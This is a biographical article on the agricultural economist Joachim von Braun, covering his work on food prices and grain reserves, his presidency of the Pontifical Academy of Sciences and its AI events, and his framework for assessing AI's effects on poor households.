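# Joachim von Braun: development economist, president of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, and his views on artificial intelligence

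## From farm labour markets to world food policy: von Braun's career as an economist

Joachim von Braun (born 1950) is a German agricultural economist who has spent most of his career studying the causes of hunger and policies to reduce it. Since 2017 he has also been president of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a Vatican body of about 80 scientists that advises the pope. He came to speak about artificial intelligence (AI) and edit publications on it mainly in that role. His work as an economist already covered the effects of new technology, and his chair at the University of Bonn was for economic and technological change.

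### Education and posts

Von Braun studied agricultural sciences at Bonn from 1970 to 1975 and received his doctorate from Göttingen in 1978 with a thesis on agricultural labour markets. He completed his habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, at Göttingen in 1983 with work on food security in developing countries. Food security means that all people have reliable access to enough safe and nutritious food, so a country with plenty of food can still lack it if some of its people cannot afford to buy that food.

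In 1983 he joined the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), a research body in Washington, DC, that studies hunger, farming and food policy in developing countries. He directed its division for food consumption and nutrition policy from 1990 to 1993, then became professor of food economics at the University of Kiel. In 1997 he became founding director of the Center for Development Research (ZEF, its German initials) at the University of Bonn. He returned to IFPRI as Director General in 2002 and led it until 2009, including during the world food price crisis of 2007–08.

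He then returned to ZEF as a director. *Professor Dr Joachim von Braun*, his entry on the website of Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, dates this second directorship from 2009 to 2021, while ZEF's *Joachim von Braun* gives 2010 as the start. The Leopoldina entry dates his distinguished professorship from 2019. He is now emeritus, though some profiles are out of date. The Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition (GAIN), on whose board he once sat, lists him as both emeritus professor and director of ZEF on the same page.

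### The 2007 forecast of dearer food

In *The World Food Situation*, published in December 2007 when grain prices were already climbing, von Braun (2007) explained why he expected food to stay expensive. World demand for cereals had grown by 8 percent between 2000 and 2006, while cereal prices had risen by about 50 percent. Prices rose faster than demand because supply responds slowly. A 10 percent price rise typically increases total farm output by only 1 to 2 percent, because farmers need land, water, roads and credit before they can grow more. All else equal, producing 8 percent more grain would therefore take a price rise of 40 to 80 percent. Stocks could not fill the gap either, since in 2006 they were at their lowest level since the early 1980s.

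On the demand side, he pointed to biofuels and to rising incomes in Asia, which shift diets towards meat and milk and so raise demand for animal feed. From 2000, the use of cereals as food grew by 4 percent and as feed by 7 percent, but industrial use, including fuel, grew by more than 25 percent. IFPRI ran two biofuel scenarios through IMPACT, its computer model of world farm production and trade. One followed governments' actual investment plans and assumed expansion in promising countries that had no stated plan, and the other doubled that expansion.

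| Crop | Price in 2020 under planned expansion, against baseline | Price in 2020 under doubled expansion, against baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | +26% | +72% |
| Oilseeds | +18% | +44% |
| Cassava | +11% | +27% |
| Sugar | +12% | +27% |
| Wheat | +8% | +20% |

Under the doubled expansion, the calories available to people in sub-Saharan Africa fell by more than 8 percent. Von Braun concluded that subsidies for biofuels that use farm crops and land work like a tax on basic food, and that poor people pay most of it because they spend so much of their money on food.

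Von Braun used household surveys to argue that higher grain prices hurt the poor overall, even though three-quarters of them live in the countryside and many farm. In Bangladesh, staple foods bought by poor households that buy more than they sell came to 22 percent of all poor people's spending, while sales by poor households that sell more than they buy came to 4 percent. In Bolivia the figures were 11.3 and 1.4 percent. On Java, two-thirds of rural households owned a quarter of a hectare or less, and only one household in ten stood to gain from higher rice prices. He acknowledged that higher farm prices might eventually create rural jobs, but the poor would still need to buy food in the meantime. He asked rich countries to drop trade barriers and schemes that keep farmland idle, and developing countries to invest in rural roads and markets. He also wanted more money for crop research, wider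 social protection with a focus on the nutrition of small children, and a place for farming in climate policy.

"The days of falling food prices may be over," von Braun said in IFPRI's press release, *New report examines the impact of growth, climate change, and biofuels*. In the model, cereal prices rose by another 10 to 20 percent between 2006 and 2015 in current dollars. Actual prices instead spiked sharply, peaked in mid-2008 and then fell back. Von Braun had cautioned in a note that the model would not show precisely when prices would turn, and he had written in the main text that supply and demand did not fully explain the price rises. He suspected that financial investors were adding to the swings, and this became the basis of his most contested proposal.

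### The grain reserve proposal

In *Alternative mechanisms to reduce food price volatility and price spikes*, a review for the British government, Maximo Torero counted 33 countries with food riots, demonstrations or other unrest during the food price crisis of 2007–08, among them Haiti, Egypt and Bangladesh. Torero headed IFPRI's division for markets, trade and institutions and wrote the reserve proposal with von Braun.

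Von Braun and Torero set out their first version in *Physical and virtual global food reserves to protect the poor*, published in June 2008. They accepted that biofuels, oil prices and weak farm productivity had started the price rise, but argued that badly working grain markets were making it worse. Only a small share of the world's grain is traded across borders, so a few export bans can move the price a long way. By April 2008 fifteen countries had restricted exports, and in IFPRI simulations such measures accounted for as much as 30 percent of the price rise in the first half of that year.

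The second failure they identified was speculation. A futures contract is a promise to deliver or take a quantity of grain at a set price on a later date, and the spot price is what grain costs today. Traders who expect higher prices buy futures, and if that pushes futures prices up, owners of real grain have a reason to hold it back. Von Braun and Torero (2009), in *Implementing Physical and Virtual Food Reserves to Protect the Poor*, reported that between May 2007 and May 2008 the volume of rice futures grew by 48 percent and that of wheat futures by 17 percent, while the volume of maize futures did not grow. They also used Granger causality tests to check whether past values of several measures of speculative trading helped to forecast spot prices. Several did, and they concluded that speculation explained part of the spike.

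They rejected two familiar remedies: a world grain store large enough to steady prices, which would cost too much to keep, and stricter rules for commodity exchanges, which very different countries would have to enforce in the same way. They proposed instead a small store of grain and a large fund of pledged money.

The small store would hold 300,000 to 500,000 tons of basic grains, for emergencies only, in existing warehouses in or near poor regions. The World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, would run it and could draw grain at the pre-crisis price. When the store was refilled, an emergency fund would pay the difference between the pre-crisis and post-crisis prices for each ton used. If the agency drew 300,000 tons and the price had risen by US$100 a ton, the fund would owe US$30 million.

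Under the "virtual reserve", a club of governments, including the large economies and some big grain exporters, would pledge US$12–20 billion instead of storing grain. The two economists thought this might cover 30 to 50 percent of normal grain trade. A permanent intelligence unit would forecast prices from supply, demand and a financial model, and publish a band within which prices ought to lie. If prices still neared a spike, the unit would alert an independent technical commission, which could sell futures in growing amounts until prices returned to the band.

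Suppose, to use invented figures, that wheat futures stand at US$400 a ton and the top of the price band is US$300. The commission sells futures at US$400, then lower, and the extra selling pulls the futures price down. Once grain for later delivery is cheaper than grain today, which traders call backwardation, storing wheat is no longer profitable, so owners sell and the spot price falls too. If the surge had no basis in supply and demand, the commission buys its contracts back at US$300 and makes a profit. If a drought is coming and wheat rises to US$450, it loses US$50 on every ton it sold at US$400. Von Braun and Torero accepted that risk but expected it to arise rarely, because the threat of intervention would keep speculators away.

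Brian Wright, an agricultural economist at Berkeley, examined the scheme for the World Bank and two other international bodies. In *International grain reserves and other instruments to address volatility in grain markets* (Wright, 2009), he welcomed the small emergency store because groups in distress cannot bid for food, so a free market will not keep grain ready for them. But he expected the store to have no effect on world prices and warned that handing out food could undercut local farmers.

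He rejected the virtual reserve for several reasons. In the short run, grain prices can fall only if people or animals consume more grain, which has to come out of stocks. But prices spike when stocks are already close to the minimum. The scheme would therefore push the market to draw down stocks when they were lowest, and a poor harvest the next year would send prices higher than if nobody had intervened. It also assumed that an appointed unit could tell a bubble from a real shortage better than traders with money at stake, and decades of research on forecasting suggested otherwise. Even the lower figure for the fund was about half the world's public spending on agricultural research.

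Wright thought the evidence on speculation was very weak. Among 47 samples for rice, he found two significant results for long speculators, about as many as chance would produce. Omitted causes could also mislead the tests. If a man always raises his umbrella a minute before it rains, a test with only those two variables will wrongly indicate that umbrellas cause rain. In the grain market, the missing variable might be an Indian export ban or news about biofuel policy.

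Torero replied after prices had started to rise again in October 2010. He counted six positive results in 23 tests, when chance alone would give about one at the usual 5 percent level, and pointed out that the IFPRI team had claimed forecasting power, not true causation. He made a better point about stocks. Bad harvests were running them down, so he argued that the test should be whether they were higher than they would have been without speculation, not whether they rose from one year to the next. He cited work suggesting that speculation had kept American maize stocks higher in this sense. He answered the doubt about forecasting with a statistical model that flags any day on which futures returns exceed the level they should pass only 5 percent of the time. He added that the fund was a pledge rather than spending, much like the reserves a central bank uses to defend a currency.

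The reply on stocks weakens Wright's case that speculation played no part, but it does not justify the intervention. Even if speculators had kept some grain off the market, forcing it out would help only if the next harvest turned out well. A model that flags unusual returns also does not show whether a bubble or a drought produced them. Torero himself conceded that economists still had no definitive diagnosis of the crisis. The case for the virtual reserve depended on having one, because the commission was to stake billions on knowing when prices were wrong.

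The emergency store was better received. Truthout's *Averting the Next Food Crisis*, written in 2010, called the choice of the World Food Programme as host "an idea not without merit" and noted that the agency had not yet formally responded. G20 agriculture ministers later proposed humanitarian food reserves themselves.

### Marginality

Back in Bonn, von Braun shifted his focus from prices to people who do not benefit from economic growth. *Marginality* (Gatzweiler, Baumüller and colleagues, 2011), a ZEF working paper he co-wrote with three others, defined marginality as an involuntary position at the edge of social, political, economic, ecological or biophysical systems. This position limits people's access to resources and services, narrows their choices and eventually causes extreme poverty. A marginal household may live far from any road, or in a city but belong to a group that officials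 and employers exclude.

The case of an ethnic minority in a remote forest shows how marginality differs from low income. Its members may have customary rights to land, water and timber, and live off them as they choose. If the state then bars them from the forest, they become poor, and a cash transfer alone will not restore what they lost. An analysis of marginality includes the rules or distance that limit them, which income figures leave out.

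Marginality matters for policy because where poor people live has changed. The share of people in developing countries living on less than US$1.25 a day fell from 43 percent in 1990 to 22 percent in 2008, and most of the remaining poor now live in middle-income countries such as India and Indonesia, often in marginal regions, so aid that goes only to the poorest countries misses them. But because the concept is broad, it is harder to measure than income poverty. Counting people below an income line takes one number per household, while measuring marginality takes many, and researchers must decide how much weight to give each problem, such as a lack of roads or a lack of rights. The poorest also did not always fall behind. In 2007 von Braun had written that the share of people on less than 50 cents a day was shrinking more slowly than the share on less than a dollar, but counts up to 2008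 showed people far below the US$1.25 line moving up about as fast as those just under it.

### Advisory posts and the UN Food Systems Summit

Von Braun has advised governments and helped govern aid organisations alongside his research. From 2014 to 2019 he chaired the German government's Bioeconomy Council, which worked on replacing fossil raw materials with biological ones. He has been vice-president of Welthungerhilfe, a large German aid organisation, since 2012, and in 2015 he joined the board of the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, which promotes higher yields on small farms.

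His most disputed post was with the United Nations. *Von Braun Joachim*, his entry at The World Academy of Sciences (TWAS), lists him as chair of the Scientific Group for the 2021 UN Food Systems Summit in 2020 and 2021. The group advised the UN secretary-general. Like the dispute over the virtual reserve, the dispute over the group was about how far governments should trust a small body of experts and who would choose them.

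Critics objected first to how the summit began. Global Issues' *Weaponizing Science in Global Food Policy* (2021) cited UN special rapporteurs who said that private companies, organisations serving them, scientists and economists had started the process and shaped it around their own views. The process offered many forums for discussion but no built-in way to hold anyone accountable.

The dispute then intensified over a plan for a permanent scientific panel on food, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Grist traces the idea back at least to 2015, when scientists at the University of Bonn proposed an International Panel on Food and Nutrition; von Braun was a director of ZEF there at the time. *An 'IPCC for Food'?* (Clapp, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), written for IPES-Food, an independent panel of food researchers and campaigners, argued that a small group had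 launched the plan and that a network with close ties to business had amplified it. It described the Scientific Group as an early trial of the new panel and found the group opaque, unbalanced in its membership and intent on a business-oriented programme of technology and innovation. IPES-Food then pulled out of the summit. Its *UNFSS Withdrawal Statement* (2021) added that a new panel would undermine the Committee on World Food Security, the UN forum for food policy, and the committee's existing expert panel.

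*Options for an IPCC for food need careful consideration* (2021), published on the Scientific Group's website the same July, replied that the protest was premature. It said critics were assuming too much about a proposal that had not yet been made and were too quick to predict that vested interests would dominate. It suggested piloting new arrangements and remarked that IPES-Food's own members seemed to be self-selected. That may be fair, but it does not answer the complaint, because the Scientific Group advised the UN secretary-general and IPES-Food did not.

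Other scientists supported von Braun's group on the need for a new body. IAP, the InterAcademy Partnership of science academies, wrote to the secretary-general that the existing expert panel had perhaps not covered the links between farming, environment and health widely enough, and asked for further work on a strong, independent successor or supplement. A paper in *Science*, summarised in Alliance Bioversity-CIAT's *Do we need an IPCC for food?*, took a middle position. It said global food assessments could be useful but should draw on indigenous and local knowledge and more social science, as well as the biophysical and nutritional research they usually rely on most.

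## President of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, and how AI came onto its agenda

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, like the Scientific Group for the UN summit, can only advise. Critics of the Scientific Group asked who had picked its members. The Academy has a much older selection process, in which existing members propose new ones and the pope appoints them.

### How the Academy works

The Academy descends from the Accademia dei Lincei, which the Roman nobleman Federico Cesi founded in 1603 and Galileo joined. Pius XI gave it its present name and statutes in 1936, and it meets in the Casina Pio IV, a villa in the Vatican Gardens. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Pontificia Academia Scientiarvm*, the Academy's members serve for life and are chosen without regard to religion or ethnicity. Stephen Hawking, an atheist, was a member. A few others, such as the director of the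 Vatican Observatory, belong because of the office they hold.

The pope chooses the president from among the members. The president governs with the help of a scientific council and a chancellor, according to *Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, a profile that draws on the statutes. During von Braun's presidency, the chancellor has always been a senior churchman. In his *Address to the Pontifical Academy of Science* (2022), Pope Francis thanked the retiring chancellor, Archbishop Marcelo Sánchez Sorondo, and welcomed his successor, Cardinal Peter Turkson. Both men also served as chancellor of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, a separate body that often meets jointly with the Academy.

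The members meet in plenary session every two years. Between sessions, the Academy invites outside experts to workshops on single subjects and reports the results to the pope.

The Academy's public statements often carry individual signatures. The Vatican Observatory's *Protecting freedom of science and preventing distortion of scientific truth* describes a June 2025 statement on the freedom of science that the council prepared and dozens of academicians signed, among them a cardinal and several Nobel laureates. Such statements present the views of a group of scientists to the pope and the public. They do not commit the Church, even when a cardinal signs them, and the pope is free to ignore them. Popes teach in their own documents, such as encyclicals, which are formal letters to the whole Church.

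### Appointment and terms

Von Braun became a member of the academy in 2012, under Benedict XVI. Francis made him president in June 2017, succeeding Werner Arber, a Swiss biologist and Nobel laureate. Von Braun is a Lutheran, and Arber was also a Protestant.

Published accounts disagree on the length of von Braun's first term. The University of Bonn's *Von Braun appointed president of the Pontifical Academy* (2017) gave it as five years, which would have taken him to 2022. The university's *Joachim von Braun remains president of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2021) gave it as four years and announced that Francis had renewed it for four more. The later version fits the date of the renewal better and puts the end of the second term in mid-2025. Von Braun was still president on 24 September 2026, when Leo XIV thanked him in *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2026).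 It is unclear which act extended his term past 2025.

### AI at the Academy before von Braun's presidency

When he was appointed, von Braun named two priorities for the Academy: the connection between poverty, inequality and injustice, and the destruction of natural resources. He did not name AI, though the Academy had already begun to work on it under Arber, with a working group on big data in November 2015 and a workshop on the power and limits of artificial intelligence from 30 November to 1 December 2016.

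Angelus News (2016) listed Hawking among the scheduled speakers, along with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook. All three signed the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016), as did Arber, Sánchez Sorondo and 15 others, many of them neuroscientists and psychologists. Von Braun was already a member of the Academy but did not sign it.

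The signatories saw no evidence that a "run-away intelligence with a will of its own" was imminent, and they judged the AI of 2016 to be far from human. They worried more about its effects on work and war. They believed computers were already taking over millions of jobs, which widened gaps in income and knowledge. They feared that profits from AI might no longer be shared fairly if companies controlled it, and that armies adopting it might start a costly arms race. They also warned that nobody knew how intelligent assistants would affect children's developing brains.

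The signatories wanted AI to serve the greater good and reduce the "poverty gap", and they held scientists and engineers primarily responsible for making it safe. They welcomed the ethics boards that some companies had set up, but also asked for outside civil boards to evaluate all AI technology, including military systems, repeatedly and in public. They suggested that developers might have to put AI software through ethical and safety tests before releasing it, much as carmakers run crash tests. One such test might look for racial prejudice. They also asked for special care with "value functions", the measures of success that engineers give an AI system to maximise, because a badly chosen measure can have inhuman results.

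In his later remarks on AI, von Braun returned to several of these points, including poverty, children and the duties of people who write algorithms. The Academy had already adopted positions on AI when he became president.

A conference on AI and democracy followed in March 2018, nine months into his presidency. The Academy's 2024 list of its earlier AI work does not include the conference. It is unclear what the participants concluded or what part von Braun played.

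### The 2019 conference and the 2021 volume

The conference that did most to draw von Braun into the subject was "Robotics, AI, and Humanity: Science, Ethics and Policy", which the Academy and the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences held jointly on 16–17 May 2019. Before the meeting, the organisers issued a statement noting the wide debate over the benefits and drawbacks of the new machines, as Independent Catholic News reported in *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence*.

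In their concept text, which FIAMC, the international federation of Catholic medical associations, also published, the two academies wrote that researchers had paid considerable attention to robots and AI in individual fields, such as medicine, employment, transport, farming or armed conflict. They wanted a joint meeting to build a fuller picture of how the effects in these fields connect. Such a broad question needed social scientists as well as natural scientists, and an agricultural economist could contribute more to it than to a workshop on how intelligence works.

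It also included security specialists. Angela Kane, a senior fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), called for regulating AI in several areas, including rules against lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without direct human intervention. Her remarks appear in VCDNP's *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (2019).

In 2021, Springer published the book that came out of the conference, *Robotics, AI, and Humanity: Science, Ethics, and Policy*. Von Braun edited it with Margaret Archer, a sociologist and former president of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences; Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of war; and Sánchez Sorondo, who was chancellor of both academies. Von Braun also contributed to a chapter on AI and poor people, and the four editors made joint policy proposals.

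### The plenaries of 2022 and 2024

The Academy then spent a modest share of its time on AI. Its 2022 plenary was on basic science, and the Academy's *Basic science for human development, peace, and planetary health* (2022) mentioned mathematics and AI among the interdisciplinary areas making progress. The Academy held at least ten workshops between June 2022 and May 2024. None of these ten had AI in its title, and their subjects included food crises, cancer care, quantum technology and the James Webb Space Telescope.

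The next plenary, on 23–25 September 2024, gave AI far more attention. Its subject was the Anthropocene, the present age, in which human activity is reshaping the Earth. The Pontifical Academy of Sciences' programme, *Science for Sustainability and Wellbeing in the Anthropocene* (2024), had AI in its subtitle. In the concept note, the Academy asked whether AI would speed up the damage people do to nature and whether it could help them live within the planet's limits. It also noted that earlier inventions, such as fossil-fuel energy systems, had helped cause the problems that scientists now have to solve.

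The first evening's panel was about AI ethics and regulation in Europe and beyond. The French and German embassies to the Holy See organised it with the Academy and the Vatican's culture department. The planned speakers were Hassabis, by then a member of the Academy; the Nobel-winning chemist Frances Arnold; Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems; Paul Nemitz, an adviser at the European Commission; and Eric Salobir, who heads the Human Technology Foundation in Paris.

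On the second day, Hassabis was to speak on how AI can speed up scientific discovery, and Maria Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, on balancing innovation with social responsibility. Tebello Nyokong, a chemist from South Africa, was to speak on AI in the search for drugs against resistant bacteria, and Takashi Gojobori on AI in marine science.

Von Braun opened the scientific sessions by explaining the plenary's concept. He was also scheduled to co-chair a session on linking science and AI with traditional and indigenous knowledge, which included a talk on the environmental impact of crops and fair access to new farm technology in developing countries. That evening he was to chair a panel on science and policy with the heads of several international science bodies and an editor from *Nature*. The chair of the AI session was the neuroscientist Wolf Singer, who had signed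 the 2016 statement. The programme dates from before the meeting, so it shows only what the organisers planned.

Francis was due to receive the members on the first morning, but the Holy See's *An die Teilnehmer der Vollversammlung der Päpstlichen Akademie der Wissenschaften* (2024) labels his speech as prepared for a cancelled audience. In the text, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with the participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2024), Francis thanked von Braun, Turkson and the members for choosing the Anthropocene and AI as their subject. He saw benefits for medicine and the environment, and warned of harm to children and vulnerable adults and of AI that manipulates voters and consumers. He also praised the Academy for drawing attention to poor and marginalised people, and wrote that he was pleased it was working to propose suitable regulations for AI, though he endorsed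 no particular rule.

### AI and children, March 2025

Six months later the Academy held a conference about one of the groups Francis had mentioned. It organised "Risks and Opportunities of AI for Children" with the World Childhood Foundation, which Queen Silvia of Sweden founded, and the Institute of Anthropology at the Pontifical Gregorian University. The Holy See Press Office's *Notice of Press Conference* (2025) dates it to 20–22 March. The organisers wanted participants to agree on a common commitment to protecting children. According to the conference programme, the dangers included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, online grooming, human trafficking and excessive monitoring of children.

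Von Braun spoke at the opening press conference on 20 March with three others. Catholic World Report's *Experts champion Catholic Church's role to promote child safety in AI sphere* reports that he described a war "at two frontiers". On the first, adults exploit children one to one, as they always have. On the second, AI lets offenders commit more sophisticated gender-based violence against many victims at once. He said that the two interact, and that the Church could not win on either unless it relied on science and engaged deeply in the debate over regulation.

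He placed much of the responsibility on scientists in companies and universities, because they write the algorithms that produce both the risks and the benefits. Catholic News Service's *Speakers* quotes him as saying that for centuries people had considered mathematics "free of ethical concerns", and that this was no longer so. *Vatican to host event on ‘Risks and Opportunities of AI for children'* (Giribaldi, 2025) has "for years" instead of "for centuries".

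Giribaldi also reported von Braun's list of risks to children: addiction to social media and its effects on the developing brain, loss of privacy, and companies that manipulate what children want in order to sell to them. Von Braun complained that draft legislation in the European Union had been stuck for two years. In the United States, he considered it crucial to talk to large technology companies such as Alphabet, Google's parent, and thought the Academy could help with those talks. Other speakers that day included Turkson, who insisted that AI must not remain solely "in private hands", and Britta Holmberg of the World Childhood Foundation, who gave figures for how many children suffer abuse.

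His most concrete proposal was for every national bishops' conference, the assembly of a country's Catholic bishops, to have an AI council of scientists and practitioners from that country. The councils would advise the bishops much as the pontifical academies advise the pope, since AI was changing too fast for bishops to follow without help. In his proposals on food, he also wanted a small group of specialists to work alongside an institution that could act. The AI councils would give bishops better information but, as advisory bodies, would have no direct power over the companies that build AI.

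### The Academy among the Vatican's AI bodies in 2026

In May 2026, the Jesuit magazine *America* noted that several Vatican offices had worked on AI for a decade or more without official coordination. That month, Leo XIV approved a commission to coordinate this work, as recorded in *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026). The commission has representatives from seven bodies: four Vatican departments and the pontifical academies for the sciences, the social sciences, and life. The head of each body appoints its representative. Members exchange information on their AI projects and on policies for using AI inside the Holy See.

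The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development coordinates the commission for its first year, with Cardinal Michael Czerny in charge. The dicastery's *Pope Leo XIV* adds that the commission will help local churches with the challenges of AI. Von Braun had asked for something similar a year earlier, with councils in each country rather than in Rome, but this does not show that he influenced the decision.

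The Pontifical Academy for Life runs a separate AI programme, and von Braun does not lead it. That academy launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020. Its president, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, returned to that commitment in the Rome Call for AI Ethics' *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026). In October 2026 the academy brought AI researchers to the Vatican together with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* names the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark among the participants, along with members of the new commission.

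Adibuah (2026) reported in *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament* that more than 200 Nobel laureates, academics and innovators were meeting at Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence, on 14–16 July 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear war. It is unclear whether von Braun or the Academy took part.

*Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, inspired that summit. It is dated 15 May 2026 and was published on 25 May. The Academy had by then discussed AI for more than ten years, but neither that earlier work nor the pope's use of the encyclical when he later spoke to the Academy is evidence that the Academy influenced it.

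He did so on 24 September 2026, at a plenary on "The Future of Science in a Changing World". Leo thanked Turkson, von Braun and the council for organising it. He hoped AI and robotics would improve medicine and strengthen food and energy systems, and he listed surveillance, manipulation, discrimination, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons among the dangers. He also quoted the encyclical on the large amounts of energy and water that AI systems consume. He argued that every technology reflects some idea of what a person is and what society should become, so greater technical power demands greater responsibility.

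Leo then spoke at length about climate change, which most hurts poor people and those who live off the land, forests and oceans. He asked for preparation before disasters strike, and welcomed the summits on climate resilience that the Academy had held over the previous two years with the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences. These subjects were much closer than AI to the priorities von Braun had named when he was appointed in 2017.

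## His main argument: judge AI by what it does to poor people

Von Braun's own writing on AI is about poverty, one of the two priorities he named on his appointment. He turned his contribution to the May 2019 conference into a ZEF working paper that December, *AI and Robotics* (von Braun 2019). He wrote that economists had studied AI's effect on employment at length but knew little about its effects on the poor. He and Heike Baumüller, a ZEF colleague who had also worked with him on marginality, then expanded the paper into a chapter of the 2021 volume. Both texts treat AI and robotics as one wave of technical change.

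Von Braun argues that AI could harm poor people because most have little land or money and rely on their capacity to work, which automation competes with. They also tend to have little schooling and little influence over how governments respond. But they could gain a lot, because many lack doctors, good teachers and bank loans, and AI could make all of these cheaper. The effects could be large in either direction, and figures for total economic growth would not show whether poor people had gained or lost. Von Braun and Baumüller expected richer people to get most of the opportunities, and wanted researchers and governments to look explicitly at outcomes for the poor.

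### The thought experiment

In the working paper, von Braun proposed comparing two futures for poor people, one with AI/robotics and one without. Comparing their lives before and after the technology arrives would also pick up changes in poverty that have other causes. Poverty had already been falling for decades, largely because of economic growth and social protection, so any further fall after AI spreads may not be due to AI.

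Poverty can also fall while inequality rises. Suppose AI raises a farm labourer's income by 5 percent and a landowner's by 50 percent. The labourer is less poor, but the gap between them has grown. Von Braun counted this gap as a possible harm in itself, because people judge their situation partly by comparing themselves with others.

To make this comparison, he drew up a framework of what determines a poor household's income and well-being, and marked where AI and robotics could affect them. He warned that the poor are a very mixed group, so the same technology could help some and hurt others.

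### Six paths from AI to poor households

In health, AI could make expert knowledge cheaper. Software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis lets a health worker in a remote district do part of a specialist's job. Another example is the Child Growth Monitor from Welthungerhilfe, the aid organisation of which von Braun is vice-president. It scans a child with a phone's infrared camera and uses machine learning to detect malnutrition, which could replace weighing and measuring by hand, a slow and often inaccurate method. But a model trained on some groups of people may fail on others, and people who never reach a clinic leave no records to train it on. Even an accurate diagnosis is useful only if the patient can get treatment.

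AI can help education by adapting lessons to each pupil, and speech recognition can give people who cannot read access to information. But many poor children fall behind for reasons that software does not remove, such as school fees or long hours of work. If only better-off pupils can use AI tutors, the gap widens. Who benefits depends on electricity, data costs, language, basic computer skills and often gender. In South Asia, women were 70 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet.

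Von Braun thought AI could help public services most by finding the poor, since household surveys are costly and rare. He cited a 2016 study by Jean and colleagues, who trained a neural network to predict night-time lights, a rough sign of wealth, from daytime satellite pictures. The network learned to pick out features such as roads, buildings and farmland. Combined with survey data from five African countries, these features explained up to 75 percent of the local variation in economic outcomes. A government could use such estimates to decide where to send cash or build a clinic. In the chapter, he and Baumüller also cited a warning from Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, that welfare algorithms may make wrong or discriminatory decisions, especially about groups missing from the data. They therefore wanted data from all parts of society, along with strong data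 protection.

Von Braun's account of how AI affects poor people through work rests on a model that the economist Arthur Lewis published in 1954. In it, factories can hire as many people as they like from farms and domestic service for little more than a subsistence wage. Wages start to rise only when this surplus of workers runs out. Von Braun took up a warning from Schlogl and Sumner that machines could act as a "robot reserve army", an unlimited supply of artificial labour, so that the surplus never runs out and displaced workers crowd into poorly paid services. Automation also cuts costs, though, and firms that sell more as a result may hire more people. Which effect is larger depends on which jobs disappear, which appear, and whether poor people have the skills for the new ones. Von Braun wanted governments to invest in skills and extend social protection to everyone, but acknowledged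 that low-income countries would struggle to raise the taxes to pay for it.

On small farms, AI can identify a plant disease from a photograph or tailor weather and price information to one location. Apps also let farmers rent machines they can't afford to buy, though these machines can take work from farm labourers. Von Braun thought the benefits would depend on whether poor farmers could use the tools, and suggested combining several services in one simple platform.

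The last path is political voice. Automatic translation can help people follow politics and vote, while other AI tools can flood them with false information. Workers also lose influence when machines take over their jobs. Von Braun and Baumüller thought poor people were more likely to gain power from AI if they organised to get access to it, for example to secure their land rights.

### One farm household

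These paths can affect the same family. A hypothetical household harvests 1.5 tons of maize a year, eats one ton and sells the rest. One member also earns US$150 a year weeding on a larger farm. The family then uses an AI service to predict when the rains will settle in and to identify a leaf disease from a photograph, and its harvest rises to 1.8 tons.

| Situation | Maize sold | Price per ton | Wages | Loan repayment | Cash for the year |
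|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.5 tons | $250 | $150 | none | $275 |
| Only this household gets advice | 0.8 tons | $250 | $150 | none | $350 |
| Its neighbours get advice too | 0.8 tons | $200 | $150 | none | $310 |
| The larger farm also rents a weeding machine | 0.8 tons | $200 | $75 | none | $235 |
| The household also gets a fertiliser loan | 1.2 tons | $200 | $75 | $48 | $267 |

The advice is worth $75 to the family while nobody else has it. Once the neighbours also harvest more, the local price drops and the family loses over half of that gain. The weeding machine then halves its wages, leaving the family worse off than at the start.

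Credit nearly closes the gap. Banks often refuse small farmers because they cannot judge the risk, but a lender can now estimate it from phone records and satellite images. The Kenyan company Apollo Agriculture makes loans this way and bundles them with insurance. In this example, the family borrows $40 for fertiliser, grows another 0.4 tons and repays $48. If the lender rejects the application because its model was trained on too few farms like this one, the family stays at $235.

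A landless neighbour who buys a ton of maize a year saves $50 at the lower price, but loses $75 if the machine also halves her wages. Whether a household gains depends on whether it mainly buys or sells food, as in von Braun's work on grain prices, but here it also depends on how much of its income comes from wages.

The thought experiment can change the conclusion. If a dry spell would have cut the harvest to 1.1 tons without the forecast, the family would have had only $175, even at the old price and wage. With AI it has $267, so it is better off than it would have been, although it has less cash than the year before.

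### Robot rights and the limits of the framework

In the chapter, von Braun and Baumüller wrote that robots' rights receive too much attention and the effects of AI and robotics on poorer people too little. They cited Birhane and van Dijk, who argued in 2020 for discussing human welfare instead. Von Braun's working paper does not include this criticism. The criticism is about priorities and leaves open whether a robot could ever be a person. Someone who thinks future machines might deserve rights could still agree that the 736 million people who lived in extreme poverty in 2015 should come first.

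The comparison is a weak argument, though, and the two economists do not need it to make their case for studying the poor. They did not measure how much attention either subject gets, or show that work on robot rights takes researchers or money away from work on poverty.

Von Braun and Baumüller acknowledged that evidence was scarce, the technology was changing quickly and nobody could predict how governments would regulate it. Von Braun ended the working paper by calling for scenarios and economic models, and he and Baumüller repeated the call in the chapter. Their framework lists where AI might affect poor people, but doesn't estimate how large the effects are or whether the gains outweigh the harms.

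Few researchers seem to have built on the working paper. RePEc, a database of economics papers, lists it as *AI and Robotics Implications for the Poor* (2019) and records six works that cite it, five of them in ZEF's own series. But other economists studied several of the same questions.

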